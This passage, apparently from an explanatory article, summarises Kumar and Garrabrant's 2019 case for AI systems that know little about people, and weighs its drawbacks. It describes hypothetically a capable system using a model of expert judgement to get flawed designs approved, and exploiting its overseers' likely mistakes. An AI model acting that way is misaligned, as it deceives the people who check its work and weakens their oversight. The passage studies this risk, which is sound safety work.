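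An assistant that follows norms still needs prediction, because it has to learn what each user wants, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. To respect the friend's values, it has to know that her parents matter more to her than the salary, and the norms then govern how it uses that knowledge.

### The case for systems that know less about people

If a detailed model of people is easy to misuse, developers could try to build some systems without one. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant recommend more work on this approach. They worry most about losing the ability to check a system's output independently. Suppose a very capable system designs a transport network for a new city, and experts find the design convincing. If the system knows a lot about engineering and little about people, the design probably convinced them because it is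 good. If the system also has a detailed model of what experts approve of, it may have found a bad design that looks good to them.

For example, suppose half of all candidate designs are good and experts approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, 90% of approved designs are good. If the system can predict the experts' judgements well enough to get 80% of its bad designs approved, that share falls to 53%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student preparing for an exam by studying old exam papers. The student's mark is then a less reliable measure of how well he knows the subject.

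Leaving out human models doesn't remove this problem completely. If developers reject every design in which they find a flaw and adjust the system each time, they will gradually select for flaws they can't find. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when developers intervene and not at every step of the system's own search.

Kumar and Garrabrant also fear the effects of a programming error. If a mistake reversed the sign of a system's goal, a system meant to solve puzzles would fail to solve them, but one meant to satisfy human values might work against them. A system that understands people can also find the mistakes its overseers are likely to make, and outsiders could threaten the things the system values to control it. They add that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

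Building AI systems without human models would have serious drawbacks. Telling a system what we want is hard without letting it learn about us, because explicit instructions nearly always leave out something we care about. Systems that understand people are also more useful, so a developer who avoided human models would have trouble competing. One objection is that people couldn't closely supervise how a system without human models thinks, because it would learn about them from their supervision. That oversight might reduce the danger more than the system's ignorance of people would.

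Kumar and Garrabrant offered their arguments as reasons for caution and did not claim they were decisive. They suggested training systems in computer-generated virtual worlds, where a system would learn far less about people than it does from human text and video. Today's leading assistants instead learn from enormous amounts of human writing. The proposal now looks more suitable for specialised systems, such as one that proves theorems or designs molecules. Even those systems would learn something about people from which problems they were given. The transport network would be hard to design without knowing about people, for example that they want shelter while they wait for a bus.
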